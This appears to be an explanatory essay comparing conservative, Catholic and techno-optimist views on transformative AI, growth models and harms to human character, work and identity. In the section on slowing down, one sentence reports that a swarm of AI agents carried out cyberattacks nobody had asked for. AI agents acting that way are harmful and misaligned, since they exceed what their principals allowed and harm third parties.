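# Conservative and religious views on transformative AI, economic growth and human nature

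## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Many conservative and religious thinkers ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) can make societies much richer without changing what people are. They disagree about the answer, and they are often discussing different things. When a pope, a Republican senator and a Silicon Valley investor speak of AI and human nature, they may have different harms in mind, or no harm at all.

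The premise that AI could bring very large gains has support from prominent economists. In *We Must Act Now* (2026), a statement from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, sixteen Nobel laureates joined other economists and AI researchers in warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. The signatories named large-scale job displacement among the risks and major gains in living standards among the opportunities (Fortune, 2026). Thinkers who ask about human nature want to know how such changes would affect people themselves, beyond the jobs and living standards that economists usually measure.

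### Transformative AI and economic growth

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, for example by doing most of the work that people now do for pay. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, began defining it by its effects in this way in 2016. Its staff later found that most readers underestimated the scale they had in mind, perhaps because many people were already using "fourth industrial revolution" to mean something much smaller. To correct this, they charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. These measures changed far more after the first Industrial Revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

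Other definitions depend on what the machines can do. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) defines the term as AI that lets unaided machines perform every economically valuable task better than humans can. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe a 2025 conference at which they asked economists to assume a "country of geniuses in a data center". The phrase comes from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and means millions of systems that match or beat the brightest humans in nearly every mental task and work 10 to 100 times faster. AI that took over half of all paid work might well meet Open Philanthropy's definition, but it would not meet Growiec and Prettner's, and many people would still have jobs. Predictions that work will end altogether therefore need the stronger definition.

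Our World in Data's *What is economic growth?* (2021) defines economic growth as a society producing more and better economic goods and services. It also warns against confusing growth with gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of it. The word "economic" excludes whatever people cannot produce, such as friendships, and whatever they cannot delegate, such as breathing. GDP is narrower still, because it leaves out what family members do for each other without pay, as Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky points out on his blog, Cold Takes. Measured growth can therefore rise partly because people have stopped doing things for one another, as when a paid app replaces a father who read to his daughter at bedtime. GDP can also understate growth because it misses much of the value of free digital services, a problem that Diane Coyle and John Poquiz take up in the volume that Agrawal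 and colleagues introduce.

The speed of growth is easiest to grasp as a doubling time, the number of years output takes to double. If output grows at a yearly rate *g*, the doubling time *t* solves (1 + *g*)^*t* = 2, which gives *t* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*).

| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | about 35 years | 1.8 times as large |
| 10 percent | about 7 years | 17 times as large |
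| 30 percent | about 2.6 years | about 2,600 times as large |

The top row is close to the historical trend in world output growth, which *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) puts at 2.07 percent a year. The bottom row comes from the boldest forecasts, and economists dispute whether growth anywhere near that fast is possible. The rate itself matters to the argument about human nature because it determines how long families, schools and churches have to adjust. At 2 percent, the economy doubles about twice in a lifetime, so they have decades to adjust to each doubling. At 30 percent, it doubles in under three years.

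### What AI can do at the end of 2026

AI has not yet changed the economy on that scale, but its abilities are growing fast. The evaluation organisation METR tracks them by "time horizon", the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long human testers took to do them. On METR's original chart, that length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities that matter for AI research are still rising fast and are getting harder to measure. Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

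The models do less well on tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR's researchers had models design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful, and the models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two highest-ranked, on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. But Ethan Mollick, who writes widely about the use of AI, thinks the newest model is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026). He adds that this standard leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most jobs as a whole.

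People can come to depend on a tool with worse judgment than their own if it is quicker and less trouble to use, so their better judgment is only limited reassurance.

### Three kinds of damage to human nature

Human nature, in the loosest sense, is whatever makes a being human. Some authors think it is a fixed essence, others a set of typical capacities and limits, and others a character that people form through practice. Some philosophers doubt that it exists. People who fear that AI will damage human nature generally mean one of three things.

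They may mean changing the species itself, through genetic enhancement or by merging human bodies and brains with machines. Suppose a fertility clinic offers a couple an AI model's ranking of their embryos by predicted intelligence, and all their friends have accepted such an offer. The child they choose may be healthy and happy. The objection is that parents have begun to choose their children's traits instead of accepting the children they are given, and that after enough generations the result may be a different kind of creature. Transhumanists, who want people to use technology to overcome the present limits of body and mind, welcome this prospect.

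Or they may mean that people's capacities and character grow weaker, including their judgment, attention, patience and ability to love. This can happen without any change in biology. Suppose a man quarrels with his wife and asks an AI model to write his apology. The message is better than anything he would have written, and she is moved by it. But he has skipped the work of figuring out what he did wrong, and if he skips it every time, he may lose the ability to do it. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* includes "the functional extinction of critical thinking" among the possible results of AI, alongside an immense improvement in what people can achieve intellectually. Both could happen at once, to different people or even to the same person.

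The remaining worry is about the roles through which people understand who they are, such as worker, parent and believer. For example, a 50-year-old bookkeeper might lose her job to an AI system and receive enough money from the state to live as she did before. She would still be as good with figures, but she would have lost the colleagues who relied on her and would no longer know what to say when a stranger asks what she does.

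A believer's role may shrink without disappearing. The Christian research organisation Barna found that 72 percent of practising Christians in the United States were concerned about AI replacing pastors or other spiritual leaders, and 65 percent about it starting to act as a replacement for God. Yet 30 percent of all US adults agreed that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as a pastor's. These opinions do not show that anyone has replaced a pastor with a chatbot. Researchers from several universities found that AI systems tend to leave out religious perspectives when users ask about matters such as grief, marriage or guilt, according to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026).

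Each of the three harms can occur without the others. A surgeon may lose her skill because a machine makes the decisions, yet keep her title and standing, while the bookkeeper loses only her standing. A law against embryo selection would help neither of them, and a generous public income would help the bookkeeper pay her rent but wouldn't restore her standing. The harms also require different evidence. Researchers can test within months whether people who rely on AI get worse at a task, but nobody alive will see what selection does to the species over ten generations.

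### Two meanings of "conservative"

In everyday speech "conservative" marks a place on the political spectrum, and in the United States it mostly refers to Republican politicians and their voters. Philosophers use the word for an outlook, which many of them understand as distrust of abstract reasoning in politics and trust in experience and living tradition, according to the *Conservatism* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A conservative in this sense accepts gradual reform. Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman whom nearly all later conservatives claim as a founder, thought that a state needs some means of change to preserve itself. By this standard, Margaret Thatcher was a right-wing radical rather than a conservative.

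Michael Oakeshott, a twentieth-century English philosopher, regarded conservatism as a disposition more than a doctrine. To be conservative, he wrote in a passage reprinted by the Jack Miller Center, is to prefer, among other things, "the sufficient to the superabundant". Someone with that disposition has reservations about an AI boom even before anyone has shown that it does harm, because its advocates promise superabundance. In another strand of conservative thought, the political philosopher John Gray, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that people receive their identities from histories they did not choose. If he is right, anyone who advises the bookkeeper to find a new identity misunderstands what she has lost.

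Some people on the American political right share this outlook, while others hold nearly the opposite one. The American Conservative divides the right into three camps. The sceptics, many of them religious or populist, include the Missouri senator Josh Hawley. The techno-optimists, who think human life improves mainly through technical progress and growth, include the investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar. Most elected Republicans belong to a large pro-business middle that usually sides with the optimists. Andreessen therefore belongs to the conservative political camp but hardly shares the conservative outlook.

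Voters' views on AI do not match the labels either. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 US adults in which 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll from the same month, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In both polls, caution about AI is more common in the party of the left, although some other surveys find hardly any difference between the parties. Democrats' caution need not make them philosophical conservatives. Labow notes that the parties diverge on how far the government should prioritise limiting environmental harm, and a voter can want AI to slow down to protect the power grid without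 caring about inherited ways of life.

Religious belief doesn't line up with either meaning. Evangelicals lean heavily Republican, and Republicans are the less worried party, yet evangelicals worry more than other Protestants. In a Lifeway Research survey covered by Christianity Daily, 67 percent of evangelical churchgoers were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, compared with 55 percent of the other churchgoers. The question was narrower than the ones in the national polls, so the comparison is rough. The same churchgoers split almost evenly, 44 percent to 43, on whether pastors should use AI to help prepare sermons. But nearly half of practising Christians trust AI to help them grow spiritually, according to Christianity Daily's account of the Barna study.

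Religious belief fits the philosophical outlook no better. Many of the right's sceptics welcomed *Magnifica Humanitas*, the 2026 papal encyclical on AI and technology, but a pope teaches what he believes is true of all people. Burke distrusted universal claims of that kind when revolutionaries made them about rights. A philosophical conservative defends an arrangement because it has worked in their own society, whereas a believer may defend it because God commands it, and may want to overturn it if God does not.

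### Three possible answers

Someone who asks whether people can have the wealth without the damage may conclude that there is no real loss, because AI will change habits and occupations, as earlier machines did, without making people less human. The economist Betsey Stevenson offers some support for this view in a chapter that Agrawal and colleagues summarise. Women found purpose beyond household production after machines took over much of the housework, and she asks whether humanity could do something similar when machines handle most economically valuable work. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because many of those women moved into paid work, which transformative AI would take over.

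Another answer is that the loss is real but can be separated from the gain. *We Must Act Now* takes this view of economic harm when it calls for incentives and guardrails, as do sceptics on the American right who would limit children's access to chatbots and leave the rest of the technology alone. Anyone who gives this answer needs to explain which law, design or custom would remove the harm and keep most of the wealth.

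The most pessimistic answer, called the inseparability claim, is that a society cannot have the technology's economic benefits without its harms to character, relationships or identity. Growiec and Prettner, who write as economists and make no religious argument, describe a mechanism that would support this claim. In their account, competition pushes firms and people to hand decisions over to AI, and anyone who insists on slow human judgment holds growth back. If the fastest growth depends on removing people from decisions, a society cannot have that growth and also keep its people in practice at deciding. Their argument is about who controls the economy and does not address character. It also leaves open whether a society could settle for growth that is fast but not the fastest possible.

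The answer can differ from one harm to another. A Catholic might think that a law against embryo selection would cost the economy very little, and still believe that no law can save the bookkeeper's place in society. But anyone who accepts the inseparability claim for even one harm has to decide how much wealth is worth giving up to avoid it.

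## The optimists' case for AI-driven growth

Techno-optimists answer that giving up wealth also means giving up health and freedom, and that the poor lose most. Rudolf and Florence, in a hopeful vision of AI posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, call the Industrial Revolution "arguably the best and most important thing that ever happened", because human well-being improved so much after it. The investor Marc Andreessen (2023) makes the same point in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, noting that people responded to starvation by breeding better crops in the Green Revolution and to pandemics by inventing vaccines.

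People in richer countries tend to be more satisfied with their lives. Rudolf and Florence report a correlation of 0.79 between a country's average life satisfaction and the logarithm of its GDP per person, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Because the relationship is logarithmic, each doubling of income goes with roughly the same rise in satisfaction. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, puts GDP per person at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. Incomes in sub-Saharan Africa would have to double more than five times to close that gap, so the case for growth is far stronger in poor countries than in rich ones. The correlation does not prove that money makes people satisfied, since good government could produce both wealth and satisfaction.

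The link between growth and freedom is weaker, as some optimists admit. Rudolf and Florence think growth encourages tolerance, because people have less reason to fight over shares when everyone's share is getting bigger. But they add that industrial states happened to need a large, educated and prosperous middle class, and a state that runs on AI might not. Amodei calls the historical tendency for development to lead to democracy "very loose". He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, since it also helps autocrats with propaganda and surveillance.

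Andreessen argues that growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that only technology can keep it going because populations in developed countries are shrinking and resources are limited. He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators capture only about 2 percent of the value they create, while everyone else gets the rest. If that is right, delaying a useful technology mostly hurts its users. Andreessen concludes that any slowdown of AI will cause deaths, and calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". This assumes that AI developed at full speed would be safe. If haste makes a catastrophe more likely, it may cause deaths too, a trade-off that the economist Charles Jones has modelled.

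### Why AI could make growth faster

Suppose a delivery firm has ten vans and ten drivers. An eleventh van adds almost nothing, because nobody is free to drive it. But if the vans drive themselves, the eleventh delivers as many parcels as the first, and the firm can spend the income on a twelfth. The case for very fast growth applies the same reasoning to the whole economy. Machines have always accumulated, while the number of workers has depended on how many children people had a generation earlier. If AI can do what workers do, the supply of labor can grow as quickly as people can build computers and robots.

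Economists describe how easily producers can replace workers with machines by a number called the elasticity of substitution. When it is below 1, as Growiec and Prettner explain, piling up machines cannot sustain growth by itself, and the economy needs new technology that keeps making workers more productive. When it is far enough above 1, piling up machines is sufficient. In the simplest case, output is proportional to the stock of machines, and the growth rate is

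*g* = *sA* − *d*

where *s* is the share of output that people reinvest, *A* is the yearly output from each dollar of machines, and *d* is the share of machines that wears out each year. If each dollar of machines yields 50 cents of output, people reinvest 30 percent of output and 5 percent of the machines wear out, the economy grows by 10 percent a year. It can go on doing so without a single new invention.

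Falling computer prices would speed up economic growth, because the same investment would buy more computing power every year. Growiec and Prettner think that growth could approach the rate at which computing power has increased in the past, 20 to 30 percent a year, which is roughly ten times the past growth rate of world output.

AI could also restart an older process. For a few centuries, as Rudolf and Florence describe it, more people had more ideas, the ideas made societies richer, and richer societies could feed more people. That loop has broken down because richer people no longer have more children. With AI, a society could spend its wealth on energy and computers, run more AI systems, and get more ideas.

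The optimists' case depends on machines being able to do nearly all the work of production. If people must still do a tenth of the work behind every product, and machines do the rest for free, output can rise at most tenfold, because people can then spend all their working hours on that tenth. An economy growing at 30 percent a year would reach this limit in under nine years. Consumers could raise the limit by buying more of the things that need little human work, but they may want some things, such as a live concert, because people provide them.

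Amodei takes such bottlenecks seriously, unlike forecasters who expect AI to transform the world overnight. Cells take time to grow however clever the biologist is, and clinical trials on people can take years. Laws and habits also slow things down. He thinks AI will find ways around many of these obstacles in time, and that biologists could make major discoveries ten times as fast. Growiec and Prettner's forecast also depends on the assumption that enough investment will overcome shortages of energy and other inputs.

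The bottlenecks that hold back growth also keep people employed. Amodei expects that as long as AI does only 90 percent of a job, the remaining 10 percent will expand and pay better. Andreessen claims that free markets guarantee high employment whatever machines can do. He relies on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others, because their time is limited. But comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage. If a machine can keep a firm's accounts for a dollar a day, the firm has little reason to pay a bookkeeper more. Amodei expects AI to eventually become so cheap that comparative advantage stops protecting workers. Forecasts of the fastest growth require machines to replace people almost completely, so Andreessen's claim of high employment fits better with slower growth.

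### What has happened so far

Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects about $10.3 trillion of investment in American data centres and their power supply from 2025 to 2032. That averages 3.6 percent of GDP a year, a larger share than the United States spent on railways or electrification during their booms.

The data-centre boom has had a small effect on American output. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom, which he dates from mid-2024. He found that the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026. The extra investment came to 1.3 percent of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which counts towards the output of the countries that make it. The stock market boom also encouraged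 spending, and the two booms together raised GDP by about 0.6 percent. In *What If?*, Furman warns that the model tends to show small responses and may understate some effects.

Furman's estimate covers spending on AI and the stock market gains it brought, whereas the optimists forecast how much more people can produce once they use AI. Furman thinks these productivity gains are just beginning to appear but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2026) also find only small effects on productivity so far, though they think large and lasting effects are likely. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and the recent rise in American productivity growth mostly began before generative AI could have caused it. The evidence therefore counts against the claim that explosive growth has already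 begun, but it can't show whether such growth will come once AI is more widely adopted.

One of the main arguments against pausing AI is that AI will account for a larger share of economic growth every year. People who want a pause often say they favour growth but make an exception for one unusually dangerous technology. Their critics reply that if AI can replace human labour and growth rises tenfold, AI will be responsible for nearly all growth, and halting AI will mean halting growth. On this view, a pause now would be like a pause on electricity in 1880, which would have formally applied to only one technology but stopped most later ones too.

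If the growth models are right, the argument is a good one against a permanent ban. It is weaker against a short pause, which would delay most of the gains without cancelling them. Growth could also continue even if AI models stopped improving, because firms could keep finding new uses for existing ones, for example in robots. Limiting the supply of chips would slow these new uses too, since training robots also takes computing power.

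### What optimists expect people to become

In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and thinks that with good governance people could then have almost anything else. But he thinks life may not change much in the most important ways, and that people will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. He comes close to the view that there is no real loss.

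Amodei doubts that a task loses its meaning because an AI could do it better. He points out that hardly anyone is the world's best at anything, and that few people seem to mind. He enjoys getting faster at cycling up a mountain even though someone else is much faster. He thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships, and that people who no longer needed wages could still spend years on a difficult project. Hunter-gatherers might have thought that life without hunting was pointless, but they would have been wrong about their descendants. He finds it harder to say how people would make a living, and suspects that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would be only a small part of the answer.

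Amodei's examples are persuasive about pleasure and accomplishment. They are less relevant to a bookkeeper who misses being relied on, because nobody relies on Amodei to cycle up a mountain quickly. Rudolf and Florence are more willing to admit a loss. They write that adversity is one of the greatest sources of meaning and that a good future will be "shallower, in a sense", but they think the reduction in suffering justifies this.

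Andreessen would not accept a shallower life. One of the enemies he names is Friedrich Nietzsche's "Last Man", a comfortable creature who no longer strives for anything. He opposes a universal basic income because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals", and he wants people to become braver and more ambitious by building things. He concedes that machines take away some choices but believes that abundance gives people more freedom than they lose. Some conservatives share his fear that comfort will stop people from striving, but they would hardly expect more technology to prevent this. His solution also depends on AI leaving people something to build.

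A few optimists don't think the future has to remain mainly human. They expect that most relationships and discoveries will eventually happen among digital minds, and they compare loyalty to the human species to a hunter-gatherer's loyalty to the tribe. Anyone who believes this could accept every harm the critics predict and still want AI to go ahead.

### When optimism becomes technocratic

Technocratic optimists treat the goals of progress as agreed and leave experts to work out how to reach them. Parts of *Machines of Loving Grace* fit this description. Amodei hopes that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" could help poor countries match or beat the roughly 10 percent annual growth that several East Asian economies once achieved. If new technologies added another 10 percentage points a year, these countries would be about six times as rich after ten years. He calls this a dream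 scenario, and he worries about how to persuade governments to adopt such systems while respecting their right to decide for themselves. But he treats their hesitation mainly as an obstacle to a goal he assumes they share.

Amodei similarly fears that the individuals least able to make good decisions might reject AI tools that would help them and end up as an underclass. He rules out coercion and suggests improving people's understanding of science, which would help those who have the facts wrong. But a couple might turn down an AI tutor for their daughter because they want her grandfather to teach her. Test results might change their minds if they doubt that the tutor works, but not if they think that learning from her grandfather is part of growing up in their family. In that case, they disagree with Amodei about what education is for.

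Amodei believes basic intuitions about fairness, cooperation, curiosity and autonomy are "hard to argue with" and eventually lead to democracy and Enlightenment values. Many religious conservatives share these intuitions but rank them differently. For instance, they may think a son's duty to look after his parents outweighs his freedom to live as he likes.

Amodei is only partly a technocrat. He acknowledges that his vision contains values and political choices that not everyone will accept, and he does not want governments to hand economic policy over to an AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he wrote that people's need for meaning and purpose matters more in the end than their need for income. He thinks policy cannot address that need directly and can only buy time for society as a whole to work out how to meet it. Yet laws on schooling and Sunday trading already affect where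 people find meaning, so governments cannot keep out of the matter entirely.

Andreessen, by contrast, attacks central planning and the "credentialed expert worldview". He wants people with local knowledge to make decisions through markets, so "technocratic" describes him poorly. But he takes the goal of growth for granted at least as firmly as Amodei does. He believes that everything good comes from growth, and would have little sympathy for a town that wanted to stay small and slow.

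### Slowing down without changing the aim

The optimists' sharpest disagreement in 2026 has been about speed. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on companies to slow the rate at which they make AI more capable, which by Andreessen's reasoning would kill people. Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states.

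At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include a "speed limit" on using AI to build better AI. Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Michael Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait and has put off training its next model by at least six weeks. These are modest delays, and Amodei still calls a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

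Altman and Elon Musk welcomed the September plan. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race. People who worry about human nature would also ask what kind of future AI will bring. Amodei opened the September essay with the same hopes as in 2024, including cures for most major diseases, much faster growth and a renaissance of democracy. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts these hopes more than he argues for them.

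Amodei wants time to deal mainly with loss of control over AI, its misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption. He also says that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would leave more time for public debate. But he is hoping for "even an extra year or two", which could be valuable to engineers trying to make AI safe but is very little time for schools and churches. A child who started school at the beginning of the delay would still be in the early grades when it ended.

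## The Catholic position: progress judged by what it does to the person

Pope Leo XIV wrote that a slower pace of AI development can be a form of responsible care, four months before Amodei called on companies to slow down. Amodei wants time to make AI safe so that people can enjoy the wealth it brings. Leo is concerned with what that wealth will do to the people who get it, and he doesn't count it as progress if it leaves them less human.

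Pope Leo XIV made the argument in *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), his first encyclical (a letter of authoritative papal teaching). He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of an earlier pope's encyclical on industrial labour, and published it on 25 May, according to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The day after signing it, he set up a commission on AI that brings together seven Vatican institutions, according to the commentary *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* (2026). Palladium's *The Rival Theologies of Artificial Intelligence* notes that he had named AI as a challenge to "human dignity, justice and labour" two days after his election.

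### The teaching behind the encyclical

Leo took his name from Leo XIII, whose *Rerum Novarum* (1891) began Catholic social teaching, the church's teaching on the economy and society. Leo XIII defended private property against the socialists, but he also defended unions and fair wages and condemned employers who used people as "mere instruments for money-making". ChinaTalk's *Render Unto Caesar, Not Unto Claude* credits his letter with starting Christian democracy and Catholic trade unions, and with speeding up labour laws in Europe and the United States. That influence is a reason to take a papal letter about AI seriously as politics, whatever one thinks of the theology.

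John Paul II added a theory of work in *Laborem Exercens* (1981). He distinguished objective work, which is what people produce and the tools they use, from subjective work, which is the person who does it and develops by doing it. He thought the subjective side mattered more. If an AI system takes over a bookkeeper's accounts, the accounts may be as good or better, but the subjective side disappears because no person is doing the work. John Paul called technology "man's ally" but thought it could become almost an enemy when it replaces workers or takes away their reason to be creative and responsible.

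Pope Francis supplied the term "technocratic paradigm" in *Laudato Si'* (2015), his encyclical on the environment. It describes a habit of treating the world as raw material and letting efficiency, control and profit alone decide personal, social and economic questions. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI and human intelligence issued by two Vatican departments, describes AI as a product of human intelligence rather than another form of it. The note argues that a machine's success at tasks is the wrong test of intelligence, because human intelligence belongs to a whole person with a body, relationships and a desire for truth.

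### Why a good tool is never neutral

Leo holds that technology is good in itself but never neutral in practice (paragraphs 9 and 104), because the people who design, finance and use a tool bring their own aims to it. Suppose a bank lets an AI system decide who gets a loan. Someone has defined a good borrower for the system, perhaps as a person with a steady job and no missed payments. A woman who fell behind during her divorce and has since recovered is refused, and the clerk who tells her cannot explain why. In paragraphs 102 and 103, Leo objects that such systems lack mercy and "the hope that people are able to change", and that they let officials avoid responsibility for excluding someone.

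In *RTMH*, a long secular commentary on the encyclical, Zvi Mowshowitz answers that this is a complaint about rules rather than AI. A printed list of lending criteria cannot show mercy either, and an AI system might account for the divorce better than the list. Strict rules also often help the poor, who lack the connections to get exceptions. He is right that Leo's objection applies to much older technology. But the woman could ask a loan officer to justify the refusal, and the officer might feel ashamed and change his mind. A bank could keep that possibility by having a person review refusals, though this would be slower.

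Leo contrasts two building projects from the Bible (paragraphs 7 to 10). At Babel, people who share one language build a tower to the heavens to make a name for themselves, and God confuses their speech and scatters them. In the Book of Nehemiah, the people of Jerusalem rebuild their city wall after exile, and many repair the stretch opposite their own house. In City AM's *I’m an AI founder*, a businessman who agrees with the pope takes Babel to stand for the uniformity that results when a few companies in Silicon Valley build models that pull everyone's knowledge towards their own view of the world.

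Mowshowitz found the contrast baffling, because in Genesis the builders work together well until God stops them. He later accepted readers' suggestion that Leo was following Augustine, whose *City of God* describes one city founded on love of self and another founded on love of God. This is plausible, since Leo belongs to the Augustinian order. If the trouble with Babel was why and how people built it, what Leo is asking for still allows people to build something large.

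### Having more and being more

A care home might buy companion robots so that one nurse can look after forty residents instead of ten, and find that costs and medication errors both fall. If the managers never ask whether the residents still have anyone who knows them, they have decided how to treat old people on the basis of efficiency alone. This is an example of Francis's idea of the technocratic paradigm, which Leo extends to AI in paragraphs 92 to 94 of the encyclical. Commonweal considers this extension one of the encyclical's most important contributions.

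The managers may sincerely want to help more people with the same money, but they have no measure by which they would know to stop.

Leo argues that a society run this way gives people "having more" without "being more" (paragraphs 112 and 113). The Second Vatican Council drew the same contrast in 1965, when it taught that people are worth more for what they are than for what they have, and Paul VI built a theory of economic development on the idea two years later. Being more includes growing in judgment, responsibility, love for others and closeness to God. If a family's income doubles but the parents and children then stop eating together because each has a more entertaining companion on a screen, they have more but may well have become less.

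Wealth still matters on this view, especially to people who have little of it. Mowshowitz, who dislikes nearly all of the pope's economics, credits Leo and his predecessors with understanding the value of development and growth. But Leo would judge whether growth was worth having by its effect on people, while Andreessen expects growth to make people better.

Catholics believe that every human being is made in the image of God and so has a worth that does not depend on ability. That worth would stay the same even if a machine outperformed the person at everything, so it might seem that AI can't harm anything essential.

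The Church answers by distinguishing several kinds of dignity, as the Vatican did in *Dignitas Infinita* (2024) and as Leo does again. Ontological dignity, which a person has by existing, is permanent. Moral dignity depends on how she uses her freedom, social dignity on the conditions she lives in, and existential dignity on whether she can experience her life as worth living. The bookkeeper who loses her job keeps her ontological dignity but may lose much of her existential dignity. The man who lets an AI model write every apology to his wife risks his moral dignity, because he gives up practice in being honest with her. So a Catholic can say both that nothing will ever make people worthless and that AI may seriously harm them.

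### Limits and grace

Leo argues that compassion and love grow through the human limits that many technologists regard as problems to solve, and that removing all limits would remove something human (paragraphs 118 to 120 and 126). A daughter whose father has had a stroke learns to slow down to his pace, guess what he wants, and put up with his temper. She would never have chosen this, yet she may come to know him better than when he needed nothing from her, and he may learn to accept help, which some people find harder than giving it.

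The obvious objection is that she would still rather he had not had the stroke, and so would the Church, which runs thousands of hospitals. Leo's argument still holds if the emphasis is on *all*. Parents can do good each time they remove a difficulty from a child's life and still raise someone who cannot cope, because the child needed some difficulties. Read this way, the argument is more reasonable but harder to use, because it gives a doctor or an engineer no way to tell which limits people need to keep.

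Rudolf and Florence accept part of the premise, but they would trade some of the meaning that comes from adversity for less suffering. Leo might say that they misunderstand what they would give up, since he thinks limits produce love as well as a feeling of significance.

Leo replies to transhumanists in paragraphs 127 and 128 that grace, not technology, takes people beyond themselves. In Catholic teaching, grace is God's free gift of help and of a share in his own life, which nobody can earn or build. On this view, it is good to want to become more than one is now, but living for 500 years with perfect memory would not bring a person closer to God.

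An atheist has no reason to accept this part, but may still accept the argument about love and limits. However, the two support each other more than they first appear to. A believer can put up with ageing and death partly because she thinks death is not the end. Someone who thinks it is the end has a much stronger case for abolishing both.

### Work, and who gets the wealth

Leo follows John Paul II in treating work as more than a source of income (paragraphs 149 and 154). Through work, people develop their abilities, support a family and contribute to a common life. A public income would replace only the financial support for a family. Leo describes the wider danger as a "paradox of material progress and anthropological regression" (paragraph 154), in which societies get richer while their people become less developed as human beings. It takes evidence rather than doctrine to establish whether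 people without jobs do worse and whether the lack of work is the cause.

He also wants societies to share the benefits of growth from the outset (paragraph 158). The usual alternative is to grow the economy first and redistribute later, which is how many technologists imagine a universal basic income. The order could matter a lot with AI. Workers in the past won higher wages partly because employers needed them and they could strike. If AI does most of the work before anyone has agreed how to share the proceeds, the people without a share will have little to bargain with.

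The Church defends private property but teaches that God meant the earth's goods for everyone, so owners must use what they have in a way that serves others too. In Mowshowitz's summary, Pope Leo now includes patents, algorithms, digital platforms and data among these goods. An AI company could then keep its model but would have to use it for others' benefit as well, roughly as a landowner in a famine may keep his field but may not let his neighbours starve.

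Markets also have limits (paragraph 163). They respond to people who can pay, so they leave unmet any need that nobody can pay for or that money does not meet. Earlier popes also accepted markets within these limits. In *Centesimus Annus* (1991), John Paul II called the free market the most efficient way to use resources and respond to needs, but added that many human needs have no place in it. For the same reason, Leo doubts GDP as a measure of progress (paragraph 159).

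### Slowing down and "disarming" AI

In paragraph 106, Leo writes that going more slowly can be a form of responsible care. His concern extends beyond accidents. For example, a school that waits three years before giving every pupil an AI tutor can first see how the tutors affected pupils elsewhere. When the heads of AI companies began calling for a slowdown in September, two Catholic experts on AI told the news service OSV that the calls were worth heeding (Christian, 2026, *Experts*).

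Engineers often describe their main task as alignment, which means getting an AI system to act on the values its makers intend. Leo does not think that is enough if a few people choose the values (paragraph 107). Suppose a company's model gives a billion people exactly the advice about marriage that the company's staff think wise. The model is aligned, but a few hundred employees now have influence over a billion people's marriages, and it would not help much if those employees were thoughtful. Leo would rather have such decisions made as close as possible to the people they affect, a principle Catholics call subsidiarity.

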